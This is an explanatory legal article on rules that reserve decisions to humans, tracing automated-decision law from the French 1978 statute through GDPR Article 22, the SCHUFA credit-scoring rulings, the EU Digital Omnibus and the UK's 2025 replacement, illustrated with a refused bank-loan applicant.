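# Decisions reserved to humans in law and international statements

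## What it means to reserve a decision to humans

A reserved decision is one that a law, government policy or diplomatic statement says a human must make, or must be able to make again, whatever a machine recommends. The idea goes back to a French data protection law of 1978. Rules of this kind now apply to areas ranging from consumer credit to the use of weapons, and they differ greatly in what they cover and how binding they are.

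Take a woman who applies online for a bank loan. The bank's software retrieves her payment history, computes a score, compares the score with a threshold and sends her a refusal a few seconds later. No employee has looked at her application. Whether an employee had to look depends on the wording of the law that applies, and five questions bring out the parts of the wording that matter:

1. Which decision does the text cover?
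2. By what criterion does it pick that decision out?
3. What must the human do, and when?
4. What exceptions apply?
5. Who enforces the rule?

It is hard to specify which decision is reserved, because a single application can involve several. The software produced a score and then a refusal, and for an approved applicant it would also have produced an interest rate. A rule about refusals does not cover the score or the rate.

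The criterion is the feature of a decision that brings it under the rule, such as its effect on a person or its subject matter. Small differences in the criterion change which real cases the rule covers. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) gives bank examples under the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, whose rule applied only where the software evaluated something about the person, such as conduct or creditworthiness. The rule covered a computer that refused cash after analysing the customer's payment history, but not one that refused because the account was empty, since checking a balance does not evaluate the customer.

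When the European Commission explained a 1992 draft of the same Directive, it said that software could approve loans alone. If the score was negative, the bank might delay its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Bygrave doubted that automated approvals are harmless, because a program that ignores some of an applicant's circumstances may offer her a smaller loan on worse terms than she qualifies for, and she will probably be satisfied with it.

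The Directive let people complain to a national supervisory authority and sue in court. A bank's own promise that its staff make all lending decisions might not give an applicant either option.

### Deciding, overseeing and answering for the result

Human oversight is a duty to let people monitor, override or stop a system. It differs from a reservation, which requires a human to make the decision itself. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes an oversight duty in Article 14 on systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess creditworthiness. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models penalties for failed oversight, Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. A bank could therefore put one trained employee in charge of its lending software, with the power to overturn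 any output and switch the software off, and still send out thousands of refusals that no human had decided.

The oversight duty does affect how a system is classified. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a system remains high-risk if the person the bank has assigned to oversee it cannot in fact overturn its output. But neither the power to overturn nor the classification requires anyone to consider the woman's application.

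Rules on who is responsible for a result also differ from rules that reserve a decision to humans. A legislature could make a bank liable for every wrongful refusal and still leave the decisions entirely to software. A refused applicant could then sue the bank, even though no person had considered her case. People confuse the two ideas because every automated decision has some person behind it. Bygrave considers the argument that no decision is ever wholly automated, since humans wrote the program. He rejects it because it would leave the Directive's rule with no practical effect.

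*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) proposes a "non-delegable core" of governing decisions: those that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgment in context. A human must be present in the act of making each of these decisions and accountable for it. This is a theory of legitimate government, so it probably doesn't cover a private bank's lending decisions. A drafter who wants a human both to make a decision and to be accountable for it has to state both requirements, because neither implies the other.

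### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers say that a person is "in the loop" if they act before a decision takes effect, and "on the loop" if they watch the system and can stop it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) find this metaphor too vague and replace it with a causal test of whether a decision would result without the person's contribution. If not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If a decision would result anyway, and the person can only prevent or change it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

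If the bank's refusal letters wait in a queue until a loan officer releases them, she is in the loop. If they go out at five o'clock unless she pulls one, she is on the loop. On a day when she is ill, no refusals go out under the first arrangement and all of them go out under the second. Baum and Laux argue, convincingly, that the human's role changes in kind between the two, although an influential scale of automation puts them on neighbouring steps and so treats a veto window as only slightly more automatic than an approval.

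Delay matters less than whether the person can still change the decision in an individual case. Someone who checks the day's refusals in a batch before any are sent can change each one, while someone who audits last month's refusals can change only how the software treats future applicants. Some writers also describe a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this arrangement scales, but that harm to individuals is discovered late.

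These labels apply to individual decisions, and one machine may need several of them. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks for confirmation before each lane change, chooses its own route unless someone overrides it, and, in an emergency, brakes too fast for anyone to intervene. A regulator would learn very little from hearing such a car described as "human in the loop".

A decision can be reserved to humans in a stricter or a looser form. The stricter form requires a prior human decision, so a human must be in the loop before anything takes effect. The looser form is human review on appeal, where the machine's decision takes effect and a human reconsiders it if someone contests it. The loop metaphor fits the appeal reviewer badly because she does not monitor the machine and gets involved only when an applicant complains, though she can reverse that applicant's refusal.

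Requiring a person to sign off on a decision does not ensure that they think about it. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a compulsory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if signing has become routine. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns the decisions that AI developers keep for their own staff, likewise warns that formal authorization by a human may not guarantee a human decision.

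### What force each kind of text has

The same sentence about human control can bind every bank in the European Union or bind nobody, depending on the document that contains it.

| Kind of text | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | People, firms and authorities in every member state, directly, with no national law in between | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); the AI Act |
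| EU directive | Member states, which must reach the stated result through laws of their own | The Data Protection Directive of 1995 |
| National statute | Those whom the statute addresses, within the country's jurisdiction | The French law of 1978 |
| Departmental policy | The department's own staff, until the department changes it | The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons |
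| UNESCO recommendation | No state legally, though member states report on what they have done about it | The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence |
| UN General Assembly resolution | No state legally, as a rule; the vote shows which governments support the wording | Resolutions on autonomous weapons |
| Joint statement | No state legally, as a rule; the governments commit themselves politically to one wording | The three-power declaration on nuclear war of November 2026 |
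| Official's spoken account | Nobody; it is evidence of what the speaker takes the agreement to be | A minister's television interview after a summit |

UNESCO recommendations, General Assembly resolutions and most joint statements are soft law, meaning texts that states adopt or announce without taking on a legal obligation. Unlike a spoken account, soft law has fixed wording that critics can quote back at a government.

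An example of each comes from a single week in November 2026. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The fullest account of what Trump and Xi agreed on military AI came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in remarks to the broadcaster CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two descriptions he gave of the agreement: that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. An AI system that reroutes a supply convoy falls under the first description but probably not the second. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's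 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", without mentioning particular decisions. These accounts don't settle even the first of the five questions for this agreement.

A rule's legal force is separate from its strictness. Article 14 of the AI Act is binding law, but it requires only that someone be able to override the system. Bessent's broader description covers every military decision that an AI system makes, although it is not legally binding.

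### The French law of 1978 and the Directive of 1995

Bygrave traces the European rules on automated decisions to the French data protection law of January 1978. Under Article 2, as it appears in the final bill, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), no judicial decision that involves an appraisal of human behaviour may be based on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions that involve such an appraisal may not be based *solely* on that kind of processing.

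The word "sole" makes these very different rules. A ministry or a bank could use the profile if it also had another basis for its decision, but a court could not base its decision on the profile at all. The rule for courts goes further than reserving the decision to a human, because the judge was already human and the law restricted what the judge could rely on. Neither prohibition mentions a human decision-maker. The rule for banks implies one, since a person is the most likely source of the other basis, but a bank's lawyer could have argued that a second computer check that didn't use the profile would be enough.

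Article 2 contains no exceptions. Article 3 added a right for people to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The French parliament created an independent commission, the CNIL, to oversee the whole law and gave it power to carry out on-site inspections, issue warnings and report offences to prosecutors.

Few countries followed. Portugal did so in 1991 and Spain in 1992, and the rule became general in Europe only through Article 15 of the 1995 Directive. That article told member states to grant everyone a right not to be subject to a decision that met four conditions, as Bygrave counts them:

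- there was a decision about the person;
- it had legal effects for that person or affected them significantly;
- it rested solely on automated processing of data;
- the processing served to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work or creditworthiness.

The criterion now included the effect on the person, and the special rule for courts was gone. Bygrave compared the resulting right to a house of cards, because it applied only if every condition was met.

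The Commission gave two reasons for the rule while drafting it. In 1990 it wanted people to keep some part in decisions about them, which they lose when an institution decides from their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The second reason fits the rule awkwardly, because when an official defers to the computer's result, a person is still involved, and on a literal reading the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Bygrave addressed this by reading "solely" in a relative sense, so that the rule also covered decisions that formally belong to a person when nobody has actively assessed the computer's result.

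Article 15 was also weaker than it sounds because it created a right that a state could leave each person to invoke, so automated decisions could continue until someone objected. Norway, which applied the Directive from outside the Union, took this approach, while Belgium enacted a prohibition. On Bygrave's reading, an objection required the organisation to review critically the factors behind the decision, but not to change them.

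The woman with the refused loan would have met all four conditions. But Article 15 made an exception for automated decisions in the course of entering into a contract if the bank had suitable safeguards, such as a way for her to put her point of view. Bygrave presumed that she must be able to do so before the decision became final, and that those responsible must take her view into account, though the article did not state either requirement.

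The GDPR replaced the Directive in 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the wording about a right not to be subject to such decisions, so it was still unclear whether the person has to object first. The EU's Court of Justice removed that doubt in its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reads the ruling to mean that the article is a prohibition in principle, subject to exceptions and safeguards.

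## Deciding whether GDPR Article 22 covers a decision

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the decision "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her". Profiling means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or economic situation. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article for the first time in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In that judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it found three conditions in the sentence, all of which must hold:

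1. There is a decision.
2. It is based solely on automated processing.
3. It has a legal effect on the person or affects them about as seriously.

Article 22 omits the 1995 Directive's condition that the software evaluate something about the person, and mentions profiling only as one kind of processing it includes. Bygrave's example of a cash machine that merely checks a balance is therefore no longer excluded on that ground, though one failed withdrawal probably isn't serious enough to meet the third condition. Recital 71, a passage in the GDPR's preamble that explains the article, still refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects". A defendant could cite those words to argue that the old condition still applies, but the CJEU did not list it among the conditions.

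Most of the practical examples come from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Working Party was an advisory body of the EU's national data protection authorities. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The guidelines show how the authorities are likely to read Article 22 but do not bind the courts.

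### Is there a decision?

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. Under recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", and the recital's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

A shop that sorts its customers by age or gender to get an overall picture of them has not made a decision about anyone, because it draws no conclusion about an individual. Data brokers are harder to classify. They compile profiles from many sources, file people under headings such as "Tough Start: Young Single Parents", and sell the results to firms that want to target their offers. The Article 29 Working Party wrote only that whether a broker makes automated decisions depends on the circumstances. The outcome of the SCHUFA case later depended on much the same question, because a credit agency also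 sells an assessment that someone else acts on.

### Is it based solely on automated processing?

The Article 29 Working Party distinguishes two ways of handling an online loan application. In the first, software produces a profile of the applicant and a person uses it to decide whether to lend. In the second, an algorithm makes the decision and sends it to the applicant without anyone assessing the case first. Article 22 can apply only to the second. A mortgage lender can also consider a credit score without falling under the article, as long as its staff intervene meaningfully before any decision reaches the borrower.

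A company can't avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A later section covers how to check that they do.

The human must also take part in the decision itself, not just in other parts of the process. The guidelines describe an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and uses software to discard the unsuitable ones. Even if people interview everyone on the shortlist, nobody has considered the applicants the software discarded. The Working Party treated this sifting as automated decision-making, lawful only under one of the exceptions.

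### Is the effect serious enough?

A legal effect changes someone's legal rights or status, or their rights under a contract. The second kind of effect leaves those rights alone but is about as serious. The word "similarly" was not in the 1995 Directive, and the Article 29 Working Party inferred from it that the threshold must be close to that of a legal effect. Its examples range from clear cases to an advertisement that usually falls outside:

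| Effect on the person | Examples |
|---|---|
| Legal | Cancelling a contract; granting or denying child or housing benefit; refusing entry to a country; denying citizenship |
| Probably similarly significant | Deciding who is eligible for credit, who can use a health service or who gets a university place; denying someone a job |
| Possibly similarly significant | Cutting a customer's card limit because of how her neighbours shop; charging a price so high that it shuts someone out |
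| Usually too small | Showing an advertisement for a mainstream fashion shop to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region |

For cases not in the table, the Working Party considered whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or exclude people or discriminate against them. The first criterion is nearly circular, since it explains a significant effect as one that affects people significantly. The other two are more useful for classifying new cases.

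Whether a decision meets the third condition also depends on the person it affects. Processing that makes little difference to most people may seriously affect a member of a minority or a vulnerable adult, so a company can't assess the condition by considering only its average customer.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In July 2018 a woman whom the court papers call OQ applied to the German lender TeamBank for a €5,000 easyCredit loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank turned her down. SCHUFA had no negative payment history on file for her, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

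Such a score predicts whether someone will repay. SCHUFA assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as its members have. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

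The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and she then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22(1), given that the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone.

The CJEU answered yes. It held that the concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. On the second condition, everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. On the third, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that lenders refused loans "in almost all cases" to consumers whose scores were too low. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though SCHUFA itself had not refused her a loan.

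The ruling closed a gap in people's right to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions they are subject to. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information. The bank might have owed it but generally could not have supplied it, because lenders don't know how the agency calculates its scores. The CJEU also saw a risk that Article 22 would be circumvented, because the automated scoring would have been treated as mere preparation for someone else's decision.

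In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court applied this answer to OQ's case. TeamBank had said it obtained a SCHUFA score for every application but also weighed other factors, such as income. PPC Land reports that the court still found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient for Article 22 to apply, and noted that SCHUFA had built a special scoring model for easyCredit's riskier customers. The court required the Hessian commissioner to make SCHUFA explain OQ's score to her.

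### What "draws strongly" leaves open

Under this test, whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how its buyer uses it. Nathan Genicot pointed out in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as the only criterion, but not when another bank treats it as one factor among many. This is a problem because the agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a buyer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He compares this with US law, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers regardless of how they are later used.

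German courts have disagreed about what a claimant must prove, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* recounts. The regional court in Leipzig held that an abstract risk that the score would determine a lender's decision was enough. The court in Bayreuth presumed that the score had this influence because SCHUFA is central to the credit market, and left SCHUFA to disprove it. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific evidence that the score had determined the individual decision. They rejected a general presumption, particularly because German law requires lenders to consider income and assets as well.

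Whether Article 22 applies can determine what an agency must explain about a score. In LG Bayreuth (2025), the court ordered the agency to explain which data had shaped the claimant's score and with what weight. In LG München II (2025), a different regional court dismissed the claim and held that an agency need not explain its algorithm's logic where there is no Article 22 decision. Under the stricter approach, an applicant needs evidence of how her bank used the score, and the bank holds most of that evidence.

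Austria's highest administrative court has ruled that the possibility of an automated decision is not enough to bring a case under Article 22 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. Companies do this to decide whether to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments, and a low score can lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court considered that possibility sufficient. The higher court annulled its judgment in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that the company made any particular decision about him.

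Whether there was a decision is a separate question from how heavily the lender relied on the score. OQ had been refused a loan, and her bank consulted the score every time. Someone who knows only that a shop looked up his score would probably lose in Austria, however heavily shops rely on scores in general. That outcome seems to follow from the better reading of the SCHUFA ruling, which concerned a third party that actually uses the score to make, carry out or end a contract.

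Employers, landlords and insurers use scores too. The CJEU's formal answer covers only credit agencies' predictions of whether people will pay, but much of its reasoning would fit a company that rates job applicants for employers, if those employers rejected nearly everyone with a low rating. In an opinion issued on the day of the judgment and summarised in DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the Hamburg data protection commissioner said that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions for others. The CJEU has not yet confirmed that the test extends that far.

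### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Article 22(1) keeps the Directive's word "right" and is in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of individuals. Both facts gave some support to Norway's approach of waiting for an objection. De Cooman's commentary on the SCHUFA case lists four controversies among legal scholars over Article 22, including whether it creates a right to object or a prohibition.

The Article 29 Working Party argued that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. It observed that other provisions in the same chapter, such as the duty to inform people about the use of their data, also bind companies without anyone having to ask. Companies must explicitly tell people about the separate right to object in Article 21, but Article 22 has no equivalent requirement. Recital 71 also supports this reading, because it states when automated decisions "should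 be allowed", which implies that otherwise they are not.

Its most persuasive argument concerns the exceptions. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention if she asks. If Article 22(1) were merely a right to object, she could get the same thing by objecting. The exceptions would make almost no difference, because either way the company could automate the decision until she asked for a human.

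The CJEU agreed with the Working Party and held that this "prohibition in principle" can be breached even if nobody invokes it. The judges gave this point a single paragraph and referred to the opinion of their Advocate General, the court's independent adviser, without discussing the arguments for the other reading. Later in the judgment, they relied on the point to conclude that scoring like SCHUFA's is prohibited unless an exception applies. A bank would be unwise to plan on the other reading, so it needs to identify its exception before it sends its first automated refusal, even if no customer has complained.

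### A bank with a cut-off score

Suppose a bank buys scores from an agency and sets its cut-off at 90. Its software refuses every applicant who scores lower. A woman who scores 86 applies online and receives a refusal within seconds.

The bank's refusal is a decision, and the automatic refusal of online credit is one of recital 71's examples. No employee looked at the application. The Working Party lists eligibility for credit among the effects that are probably significant enough. Article 22 therefore covers the refusal, and the bank needs an exception.

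A low score from the agency always leads to refusal here, a stronger link than the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. The score is therefore a second automated decision, and the agency needs its own exception for it. The woman could complain about both companies, as a complainant in Austria did in August 2024 when he asked the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the national data protection authority, to rule on a credit agency and an energy supplier together.

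If an applicant scores 93 and a loan officer then studies his income and decides, the bank's decision is not solely automated. If the software approves him without that review, Article 22 probably covers the approval too, because its wording is not limited to adverse decisions and a loan contract changes his legal position.

**A clerk signs each refusal.** If the clerk signs whatever the software produces, Article 22 applies as it would without her, because her signature has no influence on the result. If she examines each file and sometimes lends to people below the cut-off, the bank's own decision falls outside Article 22. The agency's score may still be covered, because the CJEU asked how strongly the lender relied on the score, not whether a bank employee took part. So if a conscientious clerk still refuses nearly everyone with a low score, Article 22 could apply to the agency but not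 to the bank. In PayTechLaw's view, a bank that wants to avoid giving the score a determining role should be able to show that it assessed the applicant as a whole and that the score played only a supporting part.

**The bank shows her an advertisement.** Software chooses who sees the bank's advertisement for a savings account, and no person reviews the choice. The first two conditions probably hold, but the third usually does not, since seeing or missing the advertisement changes little for her. The third may hold if the bank knows from her profile that she is short of money and keeps showing her expensive loans, because she may take one out and fall further into debt. The Article 29 Working Party would also consider how intrusively the advertiser tracked her across websites and devices, what she expected, and how the advertisement reached her.

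**The bank varies its price.** The software offers her the loan, but at an interest rate calculated from her personal data. An extra tenth of a percentage point is unlikely to be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. A rate so high that she can't realistically accept it has much the same effect as a refusal, and the Working Party accepted that prohibitive prices could bring a decision within Article 22. It gave no figure for when a price becomes prohibitive. If the rate rises for all customers on the same day, that is probably not a decision about her.

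## Using the exceptions to Article 22, and how the rule is being rewritten

A bank that refuses applicants automatically needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2): contract, authorisation by law or explicit consent. Under each exception, the refusal takes effect at once without a prior human decision, and a person reviews it only if the applicant asks.

### The three exceptions

**Contract.** A company may automate a decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The Article 29 Working Party read "necessary" narrowly, saying that a company can't rely on this exception if an effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. The number of cases matters, so an employer with tens of thousands of applicants may be able to show that its staff could not draw up a shortlist by hand. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU interpreted a similar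 phrase in Article 6, the GDPR's general rule on when companies may use personal data. It required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. If the same test applies to Article 22, a bank that receives forty online loan applications a day will struggle to meet it, because a few loan officers could read them all.

**Authorisation by law.** EU or national law may authorise an automated decision if that law also contains suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example. A statute may not qualify just because it mentions scoring. In the SCHUFA case, the Wiesbaden court found only one German provision that might authorise the agency's scores, and it seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law.

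The applicant can explicitly consent to an automated decision, but her consent must be freely given. If the bank turns away everyone who declines, the consent is probably invalid. A bank that relies on this exception should therefore offer to have an employee make the initial decision instead.

### What the person can ask for afterwards

Under Article 22(3), a company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, it must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU said in SCHUFA that these must include the same three.

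The Working Party expected the reviewer to meet the same standard as someone who takes part in the original decision, and to consider anything the person has added. The reviewer may still reach the same result. Under the GDPR's general deadline for requests, the company has a month to tell the person what it has done, and can extend this by two months if necessary. Article 22 does not suspend the refusal in the meantime, so the review does little for an applicant who needs the money this week.

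Article 22(4) limits the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, even when one of the three exceptions applies. An automated decision may be based on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to its use or a law permits its use for reasons of substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards must be in place. For example, an insurer that relies on the contract exception to price policies automatically would still need explicit consent or such a law before its software could consider a customer's medical history.

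### The explanation that makes a challenge possible

An applicant who knows only that her score was 86 can ask for a review but can't say what was wrong with the decision. The CJEU dealt with this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and the dispute over its answer went to a court in Vienna, which referred questions to the CJEU.

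Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it *actually applied* to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, and she must be able to understand it. A complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step in the calculation. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

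The woman with a score of 86 might learn from the explanation that two late payments had lowered her score, and that without them it would have been 91, just above the bank's cut-off. She could then check whether the payments were really late, or tell the reviewer that she had been in hospital. The CJEU based its reading on the purpose of the explanation, which is to let people effectively use their rights to express a view and contest the decision.

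Agencies often reply that their methods are trade secrets, as SCHUFA did. The CJEU accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, but an agency that objects to disclosure must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see. National law can't replace that decision with a general exemption for trade secrets.

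### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The proposal has not yet completed the legislative process, although the separate Omnibus on the AI Act has.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, under which a decision with legal or similarly significant effects could be based solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applied. That wording dropped the "right not to be subject" to such decisions but still prohibited them outside the exceptions, so after SCHUFA the rephrasing alone would have changed little.

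The change to the contract exception mattered more. The exception would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", so a bank would no longer have failed the necessity test merely because its loan officers could have read the applications. Under an accompanying recital, companies should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, a comparison that left out human decisions. The Commission's proposal would have kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

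The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has changed its mind about this amendment at least once:

- **February 2026.** The first compromise text deleted the amendment, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* confirms. Article 22 would have stayed as it is.
- **April 2026.** After several governments asked for a compromise, the second text brought an amendment back in a weaker form. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), it kept the right, the prohibition and all three exceptions as they stand in the GDPR. Only a recital stated that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.
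- **May 2026.** The third text, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept this approach and set out the whole article again, including the safeguards and the limit on sensitive data.
- **June 2026.** A Presidency note on the fourth text, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), listed the ways in which the package would simplify the GDPR. Article 22 was not on the list.
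- **October 2026.** On 21 October the Council agreed its position for negotiations with the European Parliament.

Moving the clarification into a recital weakens it. A court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it, so a judge who thinks avoidable automation is not "necessary" could rule that way more easily than under the Commission's wording.

The October position might not repeat the May text on Article 22. Summaries such as the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* do not mention Article 22, and other parts of the package changed over the summer. In June, for example, the Presidency declined to add an article on using personal data for AI, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the October position contains one.

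Parliament has moved more slowly, and has yet to take a position as a whole. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says the report largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee. The Paypers, relying on the privacy group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser digital rules, while the centre-left has tried to keep the existing ones and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals.

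The national leaders in the European Council asked for agreement before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026). That now looks unlikely, because on 24 November the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) still described the negotiations as waiting for Parliament's position. As of December 2026, companies must still comply with the existing Article 22.

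### The case for and against a wider contract exception

The Commission argued that the change would provide legal certainty. A person could, in principle, make almost any lending decision. If that possibility alone rules out the contract exception, online lenders can hardly ever use it, even though EU lawmakers plainly meant it to cover some contracts. A bank would also find it hard to judge in advance how many applications are too many for its staff to handle, and if it guesses wrong, every automated refusal it sent broke the law.

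Industry groups have mostly argued for the package as a whole. In FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), European technology associations asked for clear, risk-based rules that are the same across the EU, so that companies spend less time on compliance and more on building their products. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council for cutting the statute and adding to the recitals, which it said gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary, a complaint that fits the contract exception well. Denmark had a similar worry about the overall result and wrote in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)* (2026) that not much simplification was left.

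EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, opposed any reopening of Article 22. It warned that the Commission's wording could make automated decisions easier to justify wherever there is a contract, and contracts cover important matters such as loans, jobs, housing and insurance. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi called for the whole package to be rejected.

The data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly, following the 2017 guidelines. The Commission's wording would have replaced that reading. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor issued a joint opinion on the package. The Society for Computers and Law's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they had serious concerns about the GDPR changes. The Council's Presidency took account of the opinion when it prepared the April text.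 Many governments also objected that the Commission had not assessed the proposal's impact, particularly on fundamental rights.

Both sides have a point. The narrow reading leaves lenders unsure whether they may automate at all. The wider reading would make human review on appeal the normal rule for contracts, so people who never ask for a review would lose the human decision and get nothing in return. A drafter could reduce the uncertainty without adopting the wider reading, for example by naming the types of contract for which automation is acceptable.

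### The United Kingdom's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU and has since gone further than the Commission proposed. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026.

**Article 22A** defines a *significant decision* as one that has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant effect, which is much the same criterion as in the EU. It treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

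**Article 22B** restricts two groups of automated significant decisions. The first is decisions based even partly on sensitive data, which require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If the organisation relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. The second is decisions for which the organisation relies on a "recognised legitimate interest" to process the data. These interests are purposes listed in statute, such as preventing crime or responding to emergencies, for which an organisation does not have to weigh its interests against the individual's.

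An organisation may automate all other significant decisions without relying on an exception, although it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Under Article 22C, it must also give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

**Article 22D** lets the Secretary of State specify by regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions have a similarly significant effect. Ministers can therefore change which decisions the rule covers without a new Act, though Parliament must approve the regulations.

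### The same refusal in Frankfurt and in London

Suppose the bank with the cut-off of 90 has a branch in each city, and its software refuses the woman with a score of 86 at both branches. The software uses her income and payment history but no sensitive data.

| Question | Frankfurt | London |
|---|---|---|
| May software refuse her alone? | Only under one of the three exceptions | Yes, if the bank has an ordinary legal basis other than a recognised legitimate interest |
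| What must the bank be able to show? | That automation was necessary for the contract, authorised by law or covered by her explicit consent | That the safeguards are in place |
| Does the refusal take effect before a human looks at it? | Yes, if an exception applies; otherwise the refusal is unlawful | Yes |
| What can she ask for? | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and contest the refusal, and an explanation of the logic | Human intervention, a chance to make representations and contest the refusal, and information about the decision |

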